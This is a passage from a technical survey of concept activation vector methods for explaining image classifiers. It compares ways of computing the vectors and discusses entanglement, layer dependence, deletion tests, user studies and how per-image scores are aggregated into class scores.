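| Difference of means | 82.3% | 53.9% | 15.5% |
| Trained on outlines | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |
| Average of classifier and outlines | 84.8% | 58.6% | 20.5% |

Training on outlines gave the worst accuracy on ordinary pictures and the best on pictures with new backgrounds. Pooling improved all three measures for every kind of vector, with the small exception of the segmentation score for outline-trained vectors, which was 23.1% without pooling.

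Even the best hard accuracy was only about 11 points above chance. This suggests that all the vectors depend heavily on context, but part of the drop could be due to small objects. The classifier adds up evidence from the whole image, and some objects covered as little as 1% of it. A new background with unusual activations can outweigh such a small object even if the vector represents it well. The segmentation scores also depend on how much of the image the concept covers, because they measure a share inside a mask.

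A third measure, augmentation robustness, tests whether the vector ignores changes that leave the concept in place, such as flipping the image or removing its colour:

$$R = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \frac{|v_C \cdot \Delta a(x)|}{\lVert \Delta a(x) \rVert}$$

where $\Delta a(x)$ is the change in the activations of image $x$, $v_C$ has unit length and $n$ is the number of images. When the background changed, unpooled classifier vectors scored 0.938 and outline-trained ones 0.990. High values are easy to obtain, though. In a layer with 100,352 activations, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to almost any change, so it would score about 0.997 without representing anything. Robustness is informative only for vectors that also detect the concept.

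Vectors trained using outlines tend to capture textures more than the features that distinguish an object. They also can't represent a concept that has no specific location in the image, such as "black-and-white photograph".

### Classifier weights and differences of means

The difference of means did worst on both hard accuracy and the segmentation score, yet in *Navigating Neural Space* it came closer than the classifier to the true concept direction. A two-channel example shows how both results can be right. Stripes add 1 to channel 1, and bright light adds 4 to both channels:

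| Picture | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Striped, dark | 1 | 0 |
| Striped, bright | 5 | 4 |
| Plain, dark | 0 | 0 |
| Plain, bright | 4 | 4 |

The brightness is correlated noise, because it moves both channels together and has nothing to do with stripes. The true direction of "striped" is (1, 0). A support vector machine finds the direction (1, −1), which subtracts channel 2 to cancel the brightness. This direction gives the striped pictures scores of 1 and 1 and the plain ones 0 and 0, so it separates them perfectly. The difference of means is (3, 2) − (2, 2) = (1, 0), the true direction, but it gives the striped pictures scores of 1 and 5 and the plain ones 0 and 4, so no threshold separates them.

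Pahde and colleagues call the classifier's weight vector a filter, which gives the best way to read the concept from the activations. They call the other vector a pattern, which describes how the activations change when the concept is present. They compute the pattern by regressing each activation on the concept label. For yes-or-no labels, this gives the difference between the mean activations with and without the concept. A filter depends on the scale of the channels. If one channel's values become a thousand times larger, the classifier needs only a small weight on it, even if that channel carries the entire concept.

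In this example, the filter is better for detecting stripes, and the pattern is better for estimating what adding stripes would do. At a plain, bright position with activations of 4 and 4, the filter gives 0 and the pattern gives 4, so a map made with the pattern would mark bright areas that have no stripes. For sensitivity scores, suppose a class's logit is minus channel 2. Adding stripes doesn't change this logit, so its sensitivity to the pattern is correctly zero. Its sensitivity to the filter is positive, because moving along the filter also reduces channel 2.

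The pattern's advantage depends on bright pictures being equally common in both groups. If the analyst has no dark striped picture, the difference of means becomes (5, 4) − (2, 2) = (3, 2), which mixes stripes with brightness. The support vector machine finds (1, 0), because the plain, bright picture shows that brightness alone doesn't make a picture striped. Averaging gives such a counterexample little influence. Consistent with this, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that more training pictures improved the accuracy of classifiers but not of differences of means.

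Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of the training pictures directly in *Reactive Model Correction*. They added a green box to computer-generated pictures of birds and a light reflection to photographs of skin, then compared each vector with the resulting change in a ResNet18's activations. The table gives the average cosine between the two.

| Added object | Training pictures | Difference of means | Classifier |
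|---|---|---:|---:|
| Green box | Same pictures with and without it | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| Green box | Ordinary subsets of the data | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Reflection | Same pictures with and without it | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Reflection | Ordinary subsets of the data | 0.47 | 0.33 |

The difference of means was closer to the true change in every case, but it was much less accurate when the two groups contained different pictures. With matched pictures, the background cancels out when one mean is subtracted from the other. In Broden, a photograph with a car differs from one without a car in many other ways, and the difference of means includes all of them.

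### Applying a vector to one detection

Motzkus, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts*, compared classifier vectors, pattern vectors and Net2Vec vectors inside object detectors, which locate and name each object in a photograph. Their method links a vector learned from many images to a single detection as follows:

1. Start layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) from the class score of one detected object, such as a cat.
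2. At layer $l$, project the relevance onto the concept vector, such as the one for "eye".
3. Pass the projected relevance back to the pixels.

In the four-position example, the projection gives 1.5, −1, 0.5 and 0, the same channel-weighted relevance that ConEx computes before it multiplies by the concept map. The projection removes relevance from other directions, so unlike ordinary LRP, it doesn't conserve the total. The analyst can also start from several detections or from all the detector's positive outputs. Concept relevance propagation is the special case where the vector selects a single channel.

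Motzkus and colleagues tested a VGG-based and a ResNet-based detector, both trained on everyday scenes. They measured the share of positive relevance inside the outlines of concepts such as "ear", "eye", "plant" and "wheel". Net2Vec, at its best layer, scored highest for most concepts, which is unsurprising because its training uses outlines. Classifier vectors could also give well-focused maps at the right layer. Pattern vectors changed less from layer to layer, but their maps were more scattered, usually scored lower and often included other parts of the object or the background. For "plant", however, pattern vectors scored highest.

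The accuracy of the concept classifier did not predict how well its vector located the concept. Motzkus and colleagues had used only concepts with an accuracy above 85%, and all of these vectors would have passed that check. For Net2Vec, the overlap between predicted and real outlines during training was a much better predictor.

Pattern vectors did better on another test, in which Motzkus and colleagues removed the highest-ranked pixels and measured how far the detection score fell. The researchers suggest that the maps from pattern vectors include context that matters to the detection. A map can therefore do well on this test because it marks context as well as the concept.

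### Entangled concepts

A CAV can also mix its concept with a second named concept. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) give the example of "beard" and "necktie" in photographs of celebrities. The two often appear together on men, so their CAVs point in similar directions.

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, produced this entanglement deliberately. They generated three datasets of images of simple coloured shapes and trained one network on each. In the first, colours and shapes were independent, and the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity. In the second, only triangles could be red, and the similarity was slightly positive. In the third, every triangle was red and every red shape was a triangle, and the two CAVs were almost as similar as repeated CAVs for the same concept.

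Vectors for mutually exclusive concepts often had negative similarity. The "red" vector also encoded "not blue" and "not green", so a low score for "red" at a blue position could reflect either the lack of red or the presence of blue.

What the vector represents also depends on the pictures without the concept. Nicolson and colleagues examined a network that identifies melanoma, using concepts that experts had labelled in skin images. With random images as negatives, the classifiers for medical concepts were only 50–65% accurate. Using negatives in which the experts had marked the feature as absent raised accuracy to 60–75%, but made the vectors for opposite concepts similar. The vector for "regular vascular structures" was closer to the one for "irregular vascular structures" than to any other, probably because both had the same negatives and mainly represented the presence of visible vessels.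 They concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could give meaningful class scores.

An analyst can look for entanglement by checking whether the cosine similarities between related CAVs match how closely the concepts are related in meaning. A better set of negative examples for "beard" would include men without beards, some of them wearing neckties.

### Position and layer

An unpooled CAV can also represent where the concept appeared in the example pictures. Nicolson and colleagues trained vectors on pictures with stripes only on the left or only on the right, and measured the size of the weights at each position:

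$$s(p) = \sqrt{\sum_i v_i(p)^2}$$

These spatial norms were high where the stripes had been and close to zero elsewhere. Activations at a position with a norm near zero have almost no effect on the concept score or the conceptual sensitivity.

In the melanoma network, norms for the medical concepts were highest in the centre, where the lesion is. In earlier layers, the norms for "dark corners" were high in the corners, but those for "dark borders" were high mainly along the top, which suggested a bias in the examples. Adding flipped copies of the pictures improved the classifier's accuracy but changed the norms little.

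Spatial norms ignore the sign of the weights, so they can miss some kinds of spatial dependence. The "horizon" CAV described earlier, with weights of 1 in the top half and −1 in the bottom half, has the same norm everywhere. Averaging the norms over many CAVs can also hide uneven weights in the single CAV used to make a map.

Position dependence is sometimes useful. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise striped triangles only on the left. The class was sensitive to "striped left" but often not significantly sensitive to "striped right".

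CAVs for the same concept also differ between layers. Nicolson and colleagues call two vectors consistent if adding the first to an earlier layer's activations has the same effect as adding the second to a later layer's activations. They proved that this can hold for every input only if the function from the earlier layer to the later one is linear, apart from a component that repeats exactly along the first vector. Real networks are unlikely to meet this condition.

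In the network trained on shapes, "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" at one layer and a negative influence at the next, although the concept classifiers for shapes were over 93% accurate at every layer. Complete disagreement between layers was rare, but for 23% of concept-class pairs in that network, and 14% in a ResNet-50 trained on photographs, the direction of the influence in at least a quarter of the layers was opposite to that in the rest. An analyst should therefore check that neighbouring layers give similar results before treating a map or score from one layer as a fact about the whole network.

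### When one vector is too coarse

Even a vector that doesn't encode context may represent only some forms of the concept. Motzkus and colleagues sorted images by how much of the relevance lay along the "wheel" vector. Images with similar values showed wheels of similar size and orientation on similar vehicles. A medium-sized bicycle wheel seen from the side might fit the vector well, while the small wheels of an office chair might not.

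*Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* examines this variation by fitting a separate vector to each image. The method finds the channel weights that best separate positions inside the concept's outline from those outside it, much as Net2Vec does for a whole collection of images, and then clusters the resulting vectors. Several clusters for "car" suggest that the network represents near and distant cars differently, and vectors for "car", "bus" and "truck" in the same region suggest that it confuses them.

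Suppose the vector for near cars is (1, 0) and the vector for distant cars is (0, 1). A single vector fitted to both might be (0.71, 0.71), which gives either kind of car a score of 0.71. A truck with activations of 0.8 and 0.8 would score 1.14, higher than any car. With separate vectors, the truck would score 0.8 on each, and a car would score 1 on the vector for its kind. Vectors fitted to as few as 50 to 100 images can average out the less common forms of a concept.

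A map drawn with an image's own vector can't confirm where the concept is, because the vector was fitted to the outline in that image. In a layer with more channels than grid positions, some set of weights can reproduce almost any outline. Clusters that recur across many images are therefore better evidence than a good fit to one image. The vectors also include what distinguishes the object from its background, so a cluster may consist of cars on similar roads instead of similar cars. The method is designed to keep this background information so that an analyst can study it.

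### When the network itself uses the context

A map that marks the road around a car may be accurate, because the network may represent cars and roads together. Restricting the map to the car would then wrongly suggest that the network represents cars separately from roads.

Bareeva and colleagues found a mixture of this kind in a bird network that had learned to assign any picture with the green box to the second of two classes. Pictures of that class without the box also scored highly on the "green box" vector. The researchers computed the vector from the same pictures with and without the box, so an accidental difference between the two groups can't easily explain the result, and the network had probably linked the box with the class.

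To check whether a car vector mixes cars with roads because of its training pictures, an analyst can train a new classifier to separate roads with cars from empty roads. If it works on new pictures, including cars in unusual places, the layer distinguishes cars from roads, and the original vector mixed them because of its training pictures. If it fails, the network itself may mix them. In *Probing the Probes*, training with outlines improved both hard accuracy and the segmentation score, so at least some of the context in ordinary CAVs came from how they were trained.

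It can be hard to tell whether a network uses a correlated concept. In the version of the shapes data where only triangles could be red, "red" had a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles". Nicolson and colleagues consider this score misleading, because the network classified every striped triangle correctly and so probably didn't use colour. But if the test pictures followed the same rule, a network that used red as evidence for a triangle would also make no mistakes. Testing the network on red striped squares would distinguish the two explanations.

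In the maps for individual "person" detections, Motzkus and colleagues found positive relevance on surfboards, skis and a stop sign. A detector doesn't need any of these to recognise a person, but they often appear with people in the training photographs. If the "surfboard" vector also represented the surfer, it would receive relevance from the person even if the board had no effect on the detection. To show that a network relies on context, we therefore need a vector that separates the context from the object.

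## Testing contribution scores by intervention and with users

Researchers test contribution scores by changing the concept and observing the output, or by showing people the scores and asking them to predict the network's output. Masks can test concept maps but not contribution scores, because a network can detect a concept without using it.

Most published results favour the scores. Removing a concept with a high Visual-TCAV score usually lowered the class logit more than removing one with a low score, and integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS) helped people predict a network's answers. But the removal test uses the same vector as the score, so it can't show that the vector represents the concept. The scores also gave people little help with images that the network got wrong.

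### Deleting a concept from the activations

Concept deletion is adapted from pixel deletion, a test for heatmaps. In the definition from *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), the analyst sets the pixels that the heatmap ranks highest to a baseline value, a few more at each step, and records the class score. A small area under the resulting curve means that the heatmap ranked the right pixels first. Insertion starts from the baseline and adds the highest-ranked pixels back first, so a large area is better.

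Fel and colleagues applied both tests to concepts by rebuilding a layer's activations without the most important concepts. *FACE* (2025), another method that discovers concepts automatically, also sets the top concepts to zero one after another and records the network's accuracy.

For Visual-TCAV, De Santis and colleagues remove a single concept gradually. They first measure how much of the pooled CAV each position contains:

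$$\alpha(p) = \frac{F(p) \cdot v_C}{\lVert v_C \rVert^2}$$

where $F(p)$ is the list of channel activations at position $p$. The average of this coefficient over the random pictures used to train the CAV is $\beta$. They then subtract only the excess over that average:

$$F_t(p) = F(p) - t\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\alpha(p) - \beta\big)\, v_C$$

The amount removed, $t$, rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. If the layer can't produce negative activations, they set any negative values to zero. At each step, they run the rest of the network and record the class logit.

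The table shows the full removal of "striped" in the four-position example, assuming that $\beta$ is 1.

| Position | Coefficient | Excess | Activations after removal | Change in zebra logit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 (top left) | 3 | 2 | (3.8, 0) | −0.6 |
| 2 (top right) | 4 | 3 | (0, 2.6) | +0.6 |
| 3 (bottom left) | 7 | 6 | (1.4, 0.2) | −0.6 |
| 4 (bottom right) | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

The logit falls by 0.6, from 2.5 to 1.9. Without the step that replaces negative values with zero, it would have fallen by 1.1.

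De Santis and colleagues ran this test on 49 concept-class pairs with 200 images each. They used three networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs, and one that classifies celebrities by gender. For each class, they ranked the concepts by their average contribution and checked whether deleting higher-ranked concepts gave a smaller area under the logit curve.

| Network | Area, top concept | Area, second | Area, third | Mean rank correlation |
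|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet50V2 | 14.23 | 18.37 | 18.87 | 1.00 |
| InceptionV3 | 11.00 | 12.10 | 12.96 | 0.75 |
| VGG16 | 9.68 | 10.32 | 10.75 | 1.00 |
| ResNet50V2 (faces) | 5.87 | 8.70 | – | 1.00 |

Insertion follows the same path in reverse, as De Santis and colleagues point out, so its results add no independent evidence, but they do help to estimate the size of the effect. In the ImageNet ResNet50V2, the insertion area was 4.23 for the top concept and 0.02 for the third. If the logit fell in a roughly straight line, removing the top concept lowered it by about 8.5, from about 18.5. Removing the third lowered it by 0.04, so subtracting a CAV doesn't always damage the prediction.

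The correlations of 1.00 are weaker evidence than they seem, because each class had only two or three concepts. A random ranking would be correct one time in six with three concepts and half the time with two. Getting every class right is still unlikely to be luck, but a correct ranking doesn't show that the sizes of the scores are right.

The test also provides little evidence about single images, since both the ranking and the areas are averages over 200 images. A method could rank concepts correctly for a class while giving wrong scores for many images in that class. To check this, an analyst could take one concept and one class and correlate each image's score with its drop in the logit across the 200 images.

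### Why the deletion test is easy to pass

De Santis and colleagues deleted concepts only at the last layer, where integrated gradients (IG) has an advantage. If the logit is a weighted sum of the layer's activations, the IG attribution of each activation equals the amount by which the logit changes when that activation is set to zero.

A theorem in *Sparks of Explainability* extends this to concepts found by factorisation. At the penultimate layer, ranking these concepts by IG or any of three other common methods gives the best possible deletion and insertion results. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) proves a similar result for μFidelity, which is the correlation between the total importance of randomly removed groups of concepts and the resulting drop in the output. At the last layer, this correlation is always 1 for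 these methods.

The theorems don't apply directly to Visual-TCAV, which discards negative attributions and multiplies the rest by a concept map. Still, good results at the last layer are weak evidence about earlier layers, because ICS would pass almost automatically at a linear last layer, whereas the rest of the network after an earlier layer is nonlinear. In the example, multiplying the average excess of 2.75 by the conceptual sensitivity of 0.4 gives the drop of 1.1 found before negative values are replaced.

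A more basic problem is that the score and the deletion use the same vector. Suppose the example pictures for "striped" mostly showed animals on grassland, so the CAV represented grass instead of stripes. Visual-TCAV would report the contribution of grass under the name "striped", and deletion would remove grass from the activations. If the network uses grass to recognise zebras, the score would be high, deletion would lower the logit sharply, and the method would pass the test. The test therefore shows whether the score predicts the effect of removing the vector, but not whether the vector represents stripes.

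*Why Fake?* (2026) has the same limitation. It selects concepts that strongly affect a deepfake detector according to RCAV, then adds or removes them along their own directions to see whether the prediction flips. RCAV already measures the effect of such changes, so large shifts in the logits are unsurprising. The paper bases the size of each change on high and low values of the concept in real data, which is more defensible than using an arbitrary amount.

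A change to a different, recognisable class is better evidence about what a vector means. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* edits the activations of a photograph that a ResNet18 classified as a driveway with 69% confidence. Replacing "road" with "building" changed the prediction to an outdoor apartment building with 22% confidence, and replacing "building" with "airplane" changed it to a runway with 57% confidence. Vectors for unrelated features would be unlikely to produce classes that fit the added concepts so well. Removing the original concept alone did not change the predicted class in either case. The example covers only two replacements in one photograph.

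### Stability across example pictures and baselines

A contribution score should also stay about the same when the example pictures change. De Santis and colleagues tested this at the last layer of ResNet50V2, using 120 example pictures of "striped" for zebras and 75 of "steeple" for churches. They drew smaller random subsets of these pictures 50 times and recalculated the average contribution over 50 test images. With 30 example pictures, the average error was below 0.01 for both concepts, and even five pictures gave a rough estimate.

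Elisha and colleagues found a similar pattern for the vectors in ConEx. The average cosine similarity between a vector and new image regions showing its concept was 0.55 with 10 training regions, 0.68 with 50 and 0.71 with 200.

De Santis and colleagues also added 30 random pictures to 30 real examples of the concept, which raised the contribution only slightly. They conclude that the results remain meaningful with this much noise, but the difference of means makes this stability almost inevitable. If half the examples are random, the mean of the whole set lies about halfway between the original concept mean and the random mean. Subtracting the random mean gives a vector of half the length in nearly the same direction. Visual-TCAV then divides the channel weights by the largest one, which cancels the change in length.

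Systematic errors don't cancel in this way. A vector trained on pictures of cars with roads could give very stable scores, because every subset of the pictures would contain the same mixture of cars and roads.

Scores were also fairly stable across IG baselines, though less so in deep layers. Replacing the zero baseline with random noise changed scores by an average of 0.008 in the earliest of the seven layers and 0.047 in the last. The rank correlation between the images' old and new scores averaged at least 0.96 at every layer. An analyst can therefore be more confident in how images rank than in score differences of a few hundredths.

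### ConEx's combined map and its concepts

Elisha and colleagues tested ConEx's combined class heatmap with pixel insertion and deletion. They also used concept insertion and deletion, which reveal or hide the regions of whole concepts in order of importance, on 1,000 images from 100 ImageNet classes. The table gives the areas under the curves for a ResNet50 on ImageNet. In the pixel tests, the closest competitor was IIA, a pixel attribution method, and in the concept tests it was MCD, which discovers concepts automatically.

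| Test | What it tests | ConEx | Closest competitor |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Pixel insertion (higher is better) | Combined map | 59.11 | 58.03 |
| Pixel deletion (lower is better) | Combined map | 8.49 | 9.53 |
| Concept insertion (higher is better) | Order of concepts | 51.20 | 48.16 |
| Concept deletion (lower is better) | Order of concepts | 8.74 | 9.56 |

ConEx came first in the pixel tests on all three datasets and all three convolutional networks, beating IIA by 0.4 to 1.4 points. However, ConEx gets its concept weights by blacking out regions, which is very similar to the deletion test. This is a legitimate way to find important regions, but it gives ConEx an advantage unrelated to how well its vectors represent the concepts.

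Other results suggest that much of the performance comes from the rest of the procedure. When Elisha and colleagues replaced layer-wise relevance propagation with Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method, ConEx still scored 58.68 on insertion, compared with 54.92 for Grad-CAM alone. When they built the vectors as Visual-TCAV does, ConEx scored 56.98, compared with 59.21 for the full method in the same experiment. This variant doesn't test Visual-TCAV itself, which they avoided comparing directly because a map of one concept can't be expected to explain a whole prediction.

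The concept tests come closer to testing contribution scores, but they check only the order in which regions are hidden. They don't check the size of any score or whether the region called "yellow beak" shows a yellow beak. ConEx also has an advantage in these tests because it tends to choose concepts that cover much of the object, and hiding large parts of an object will usually lower the probability quickly.

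### Removing a part without leaving a hole

A picture with a blacked-out beak is unlike those the network was trained on, so the black patch, rather than the missing beak, may cause a drop in the probability of "hornbill". *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) avoids this problem with computer-generated birds. The birds belong to 50 invented species, each with a beak, eyes, wings, feet and a tail. To remove the beak, the researchers render the same scene again without it. The training data also includes birds with missing parts, so the network is tested on pictures that resemble ones it was trained on.

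The most relevant measure, called correctness, compares the importance that an explanation gives to each part with the drop in the logit when that part is missing:

$$\text{correctness} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\bar{\rho}}{2}$$

where $\bar{\rho}$ is the rank correlation over the five parts, averaged over the test images. A score of 0.5 therefore means no correlation.

ConEx scored 0.64, the best of the six methods that Elisha and colleagues compared, but that corresponds to an average rank correlation of only 0.28. The next best method scored 0.61, or a correlation of 0.22. ConEx did better on the other two measures, scoring 0.78 for completeness (whether the explanation covers the parts the network needs and leaves out the others) and 0.92 for contrastivity (whether explanations for different classes highlight the right parts). Hesse and colleagues had found the same weakness in every method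 they examined. The methods tended to find the important areas but couldn't reliably rank them.

Some of the low correlation may come from the test. If a network can recognise a species from either its beak or its tail, removing one of them may barely change the logit, even though the network uses both. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that removing parts one at a time treats each part as acting separately, and they call the resulting importance values approximations. The benchmark also scores each part by summing the heatmap inside it, so it doesn't directly test ConEx's score for the concept "beak".

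Schrouff and colleagues used a similar approach to find out what their simple bar network relied on. When they changed the colour of the bars, the predicted probability of "vertical" moved by an average of only 0.0011. This independently supports the near-zero ICS of colour, because changing the image doesn't involve the CAV.

Photographs are harder to edit this cleanly, but image generators can produce altered versions. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) generates faces with and without glasses or grey hair and records the classifier's output. It also models how the concepts influence one another, so making a person older makes grey hair and glasses more likely, and the change in output includes their effect. Subtracting a CAV for "young" doesn't account for these influences, so the two tests can disagree even if both are correct. Before comparing a score with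 the result for an edited image, an analyst has to decide which other concepts should stay fixed.

### Predicting the network with ICS

Schrouff and colleagues asked 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners to predict whether an image network would label each of 40 pictures a zebra. The team chose the pictures by hand and included many hard cases, such as a zebra with polka dots. All participants received basic information about the network, including its accuracy and some training pictures. One group received no explanation. A second saw the distribution of ICS over many zebra images for six concepts, such as "striped", "animal" and "savannah". A third also saw each concept's ICS for the picture they were judging.

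| Explanation | Participants | All pictures | Network correct | Network wrong | Difficult pictures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 27 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Class-level only | 28 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Class-level and single-image | 23 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.72 |

The values are the average share of the network's answers that participants predicted correctly. "Correct" and "wrong" are relative to the label that at least 80% of participants gave the picture, and the difficult pictures are those on which fewer than 80% agreed on a label.

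Class-level explanations alone did not help and may have hurt slightly. Schrouff and colleagues note that the task may not have tested them fairly, because it concerned individual, often unusual pictures. Adding the single-image scores clearly helped. Participants in the third group also agreed more with one another about what the network would do, with an average kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.60, compared with 0.35 without explanations.

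The gain was smallest where the network was wrong (from 0.68 to 0.74) and was not statistically significant. Only 11 pictures fell into this category, so the study can't rule out a useful effect. Participants also doubted whether the six concepts covered everything that mattered, and whether scores near zero meant that the network would reject "zebra". These doubts are reasonable, since an untested concept can cause a network's mistake.

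Participants may have improved without understanding the network's reasons. ICS measures part of the change in the zebra output, so it gives information about the answer they were trying to guess. Someone could have done well by answering "zebra" whenever several scores were high, without reading the concept names. A group that saw the same scores with the names shuffled would have shown how much the concepts themselves helped. It would also be useful to ask participants what the network would predict if the stripes were removed, and then to check their answers.

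Elisha and colleagues' study of ConEx tested instead whether people recognise the concepts. Its 58 participants saw a highlighted concept in an image and tried to match it to one of five sets of examples. They selected the right set 72% of the time with ConEx and 58% with ACE, another method that discovers concepts automatically. Participants could choose up to three sets, so guessing could include the right one 60% of the time. People need to recognise a concept to use its contribution score, but recognising it doesn't show that the score is correct.

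### GPT-5 as the judge

De Santis and colleagues used GPT-5, a language model that also accepts images, in place of human participants. They reused two of their networks for recognising cucumbers, taxis and zebras. They had trained one on pictures without letter tags and the other on pictures that all had tags. Accuracy on wrongly tagged pictures had shown that the first relied more on the object and the second more on the tag. They gave GPT-5 each network's explanations for 60 pictures of cucumbers and taxis and asked whether the object or the tag seemed more important.

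| Method | Correct | "Can't tell" (counted as wrong) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Visual-TCAV | 98.3% | 0.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 71.7% | 15.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 65.8% | 0.0% |

The differences are statistically significant, but GPT-5 had a much easier task with Visual-TCAV. It received one explanation for the object and one for the tag, each with the name of the concept, example pictures, a heatmap and a contribution score for each class. It could answer by picking the concept with the higher score. For Grad-CAM and IG, it received a single heatmap and had to work out how much of the highlighted area belonged to the object and how much to the tag.

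The result is good evidence that Visual-TCAV usually gave the right concept the higher score in these two networks, but it does little to show that Visual-TCAV is easier to understand, because a one-line program could have compared the scores. Grad-CAM was also correct in about 84% of the cases in which GPT-5 gave a definite answer.

The two networks were also extreme cases. The first was trained on pictures without tags, so a low score for the tag was easy to predict. De Santis and colleagues also had networks trained on 25%, 50% and 75% tagged pictures, where the object and the tag could both matter, but they left these out of the test. A fairer comparison would include them and give GPT-5 two numbers for every method, such as the Grad-CAM heatmap totals inside the tag and inside the object.

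## Whether per-example scores agree with class-level scores

An analyst can combine a concept's scores for every image in a class into one score for the class. That score may not describe most of the images, and two methods can give opposite results for the same images.

TCAV and the newer contribution scores usually agree on concepts that matter a lot, such as stripes for zebras. They disagree most about concepts that the network encodes but barely uses. In tests with a known answer, averaged contributions mostly matched that answer in deep layers, while TCAV scores were often extreme for concepts that made almost no difference. The scores disagree partly because TCAV tests for sensitivity and doesn't measure the size of an effect.

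### Four ways to combine the images

| Method | Value for each image | Class score | Images included |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | Conceptual sensitivity | Share of values above zero | All images of the class |
| ICS | Integrated conceptual sensitivity | Mean | A sample of the class |
| Visual-TCAV | Concept contribution, from positive evidence only | Mean | A sample of the class, or only images with the concept |
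| ConEx | Sum of the concept importance map | Mean | All images of the class |

TCAV and averaged ICS use different values for each image and combine them differently. Some researchers have changed only one of these. *Contrastive Pretraining for Visual Concept Explanations of Socioeconomic Outcomes* (2024) keeps TCAV's count of positive signs but replaces plain gradients with integrated gradients. *CEBaB* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of language models, keeps TCAV's plain sensitivity but uses its size as a score for each text. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021), which introduced RCAV, subtracts 0.5 from the class score so that zero means the concept is irrelevant.

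Suppose a concept has a value of +0.01 for 90 images of a class and −0.5 for the other 10. Different rules give these results:

| Rule | Class score |
|---|---:|
| Share of positive values | 0.90 |
| Mean | −0.041 |
| Median | 0.010 |
| Mean after setting negative values to zero | 0.009 |

The concept appears to support the class when judged by the count, but to oppose it when judged by the mean. Both calculations are correct, but the count is a better guide to the sign for a randomly chosen image, and the mean to the total effect over the class. A histogram of the values would show something neither number does, which is that 10 images have very different values from the rest. That could be the most useful fact if, for example, all 10 came from the same hospital.

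Nuclei area in the tumour network described earlier is a real case of this kind, with mostly negative sensitivities but a positive average.

### Disagreement built into the methods

Visual-TCAV can't show that a concept counts against a class, because it discards negative attributions before it calculates the contribution. In the four-position example, "dotted" lies entirely along channel 2, which lowers the zebra logit. Its conceptual sensitivity is −1, its TCAV score is 0 and its ICS with a zero baseline is −2.5. Its Visual-TCAV contribution is 0, the same as for a concept that has no effect on the logit. A class average of zero therefore doesn't show whether a concept lowers the logit or has no effect on it.

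In a network with two classes, the analyst can get around this by calculating the contribution to the other class. De Santis and colleagues do so for their gender classifier, where evidence against one class is evidence for the other. This doesn't work in a network with a thousand classes, because there is no single alternative class.

Discarding negative evidence also prevents errors from cancelling. If a concept's measured effect is +0.1 in half the images and −0.1 in the other half by chance, the mean is zero. Setting the negative values to zero before averaging gives a mean of 0.05, and adding more images doesn't reduce it.

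The methods also differ in how they treat concepts that appear only in some images. For the class "church", De Santis and colleagues averaged the contributions of "pews" and "fresco" over photographs of interiors, and the contribution of "steeple" over photographs of exteriors, so that the scores wouldn't depend on how often each concept appears. Elisha and colleagues average over all images of the class, so a ConEx score does depend on frequency. Suppose a fifth of the images contain a concept, and it contributes 0.5 to each of those and nothing to the others. Its average contribution is 0.5 over the images that contain it and 0.1 over the whole class.

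Both numbers are useful, but an analyst who compares a single image with the class needs to know which one they have. A photograph of a church interior will normally have a "steeple" contribution near zero, far below a class average calculated from exteriors, but this doesn't mean that the network treated the photograph unusually.

TCAV scores depend much less on frequency, because an image can have a high sensitivity to a concept that it doesn't contain. *Concept Activation Regions* (2022) treats this as a fault. It compares class scores with the share of the class's examples that show the concept, and finds that TCAV tends to indicate associations that don't exist. In recordings of heartbeats, TCAV also failed to reflect that one type of beat was less common in the class. Matching these shares is a reasonable standard for a score that describes what the class contains, but a poor one for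 a score that measures contribution, since a network can ignore a concept that appears in every image.

Even within ConEx, the class score and the single-image heatmap can disagree, because the class score leaves out the masking weight that the heatmap uses. In the four-position example, the importance map for "striped" sums to 0.57, which would raise the class score, but "striped" does not appear in the same image's final heatmap.

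### A concept that the network encodes but ignores

Schrouff and colleagues tested the rules on the bar network described earlier, which recognises orientation and barely responds to colour. A good class score should therefore be high for orientation and neutral for colour.

The conceptual sensitivities for colour were smaller than those for orientation, but TCAV discards their size. It found a significant influence of colour in two of the three layers. The influence was positive in the first two layers and negative in the last. ICS for colour stayed close to zero, while ICS for orientation was about +50 percentage points on vertical bars and −50 on horizontal ones.

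These orientation scores also show why the average must be taken within a class. They would average to zero over equal numbers of vertical and horizontal bars, even though orientation fully determines the prediction.

An unused concept might be expected to get a TCAV score near 0.5, but Schrouff and colleagues found that such scores were usually close to 0 or 1. The reason is easiest to see when every image has the same gradient, as at a linear output. In the four-position example, the gradient is (2, −1), and a concept with the direction (0.447, 0.894) has no effect on the logit. Small errors in estimating this direction give the following results:

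| Estimated CAV | Sensitivity | TCAV score | ICS, zero baseline |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| (0.46, 0.89) | 0.03 | 1 | 0.10 |
| (0.43, 0.90) | −0.04 | 0 | −0.13 |

The two CAVs are almost identical, but one gives the highest possible TCAV score and the other the lowest. Both ICS values are small compared with the logit of 2.5. Schnoor and colleagues attribute the difference in TCAV scores to a discontinuity at zero, where a tiny change in sensitivity switches an image from not counting to counting fully.

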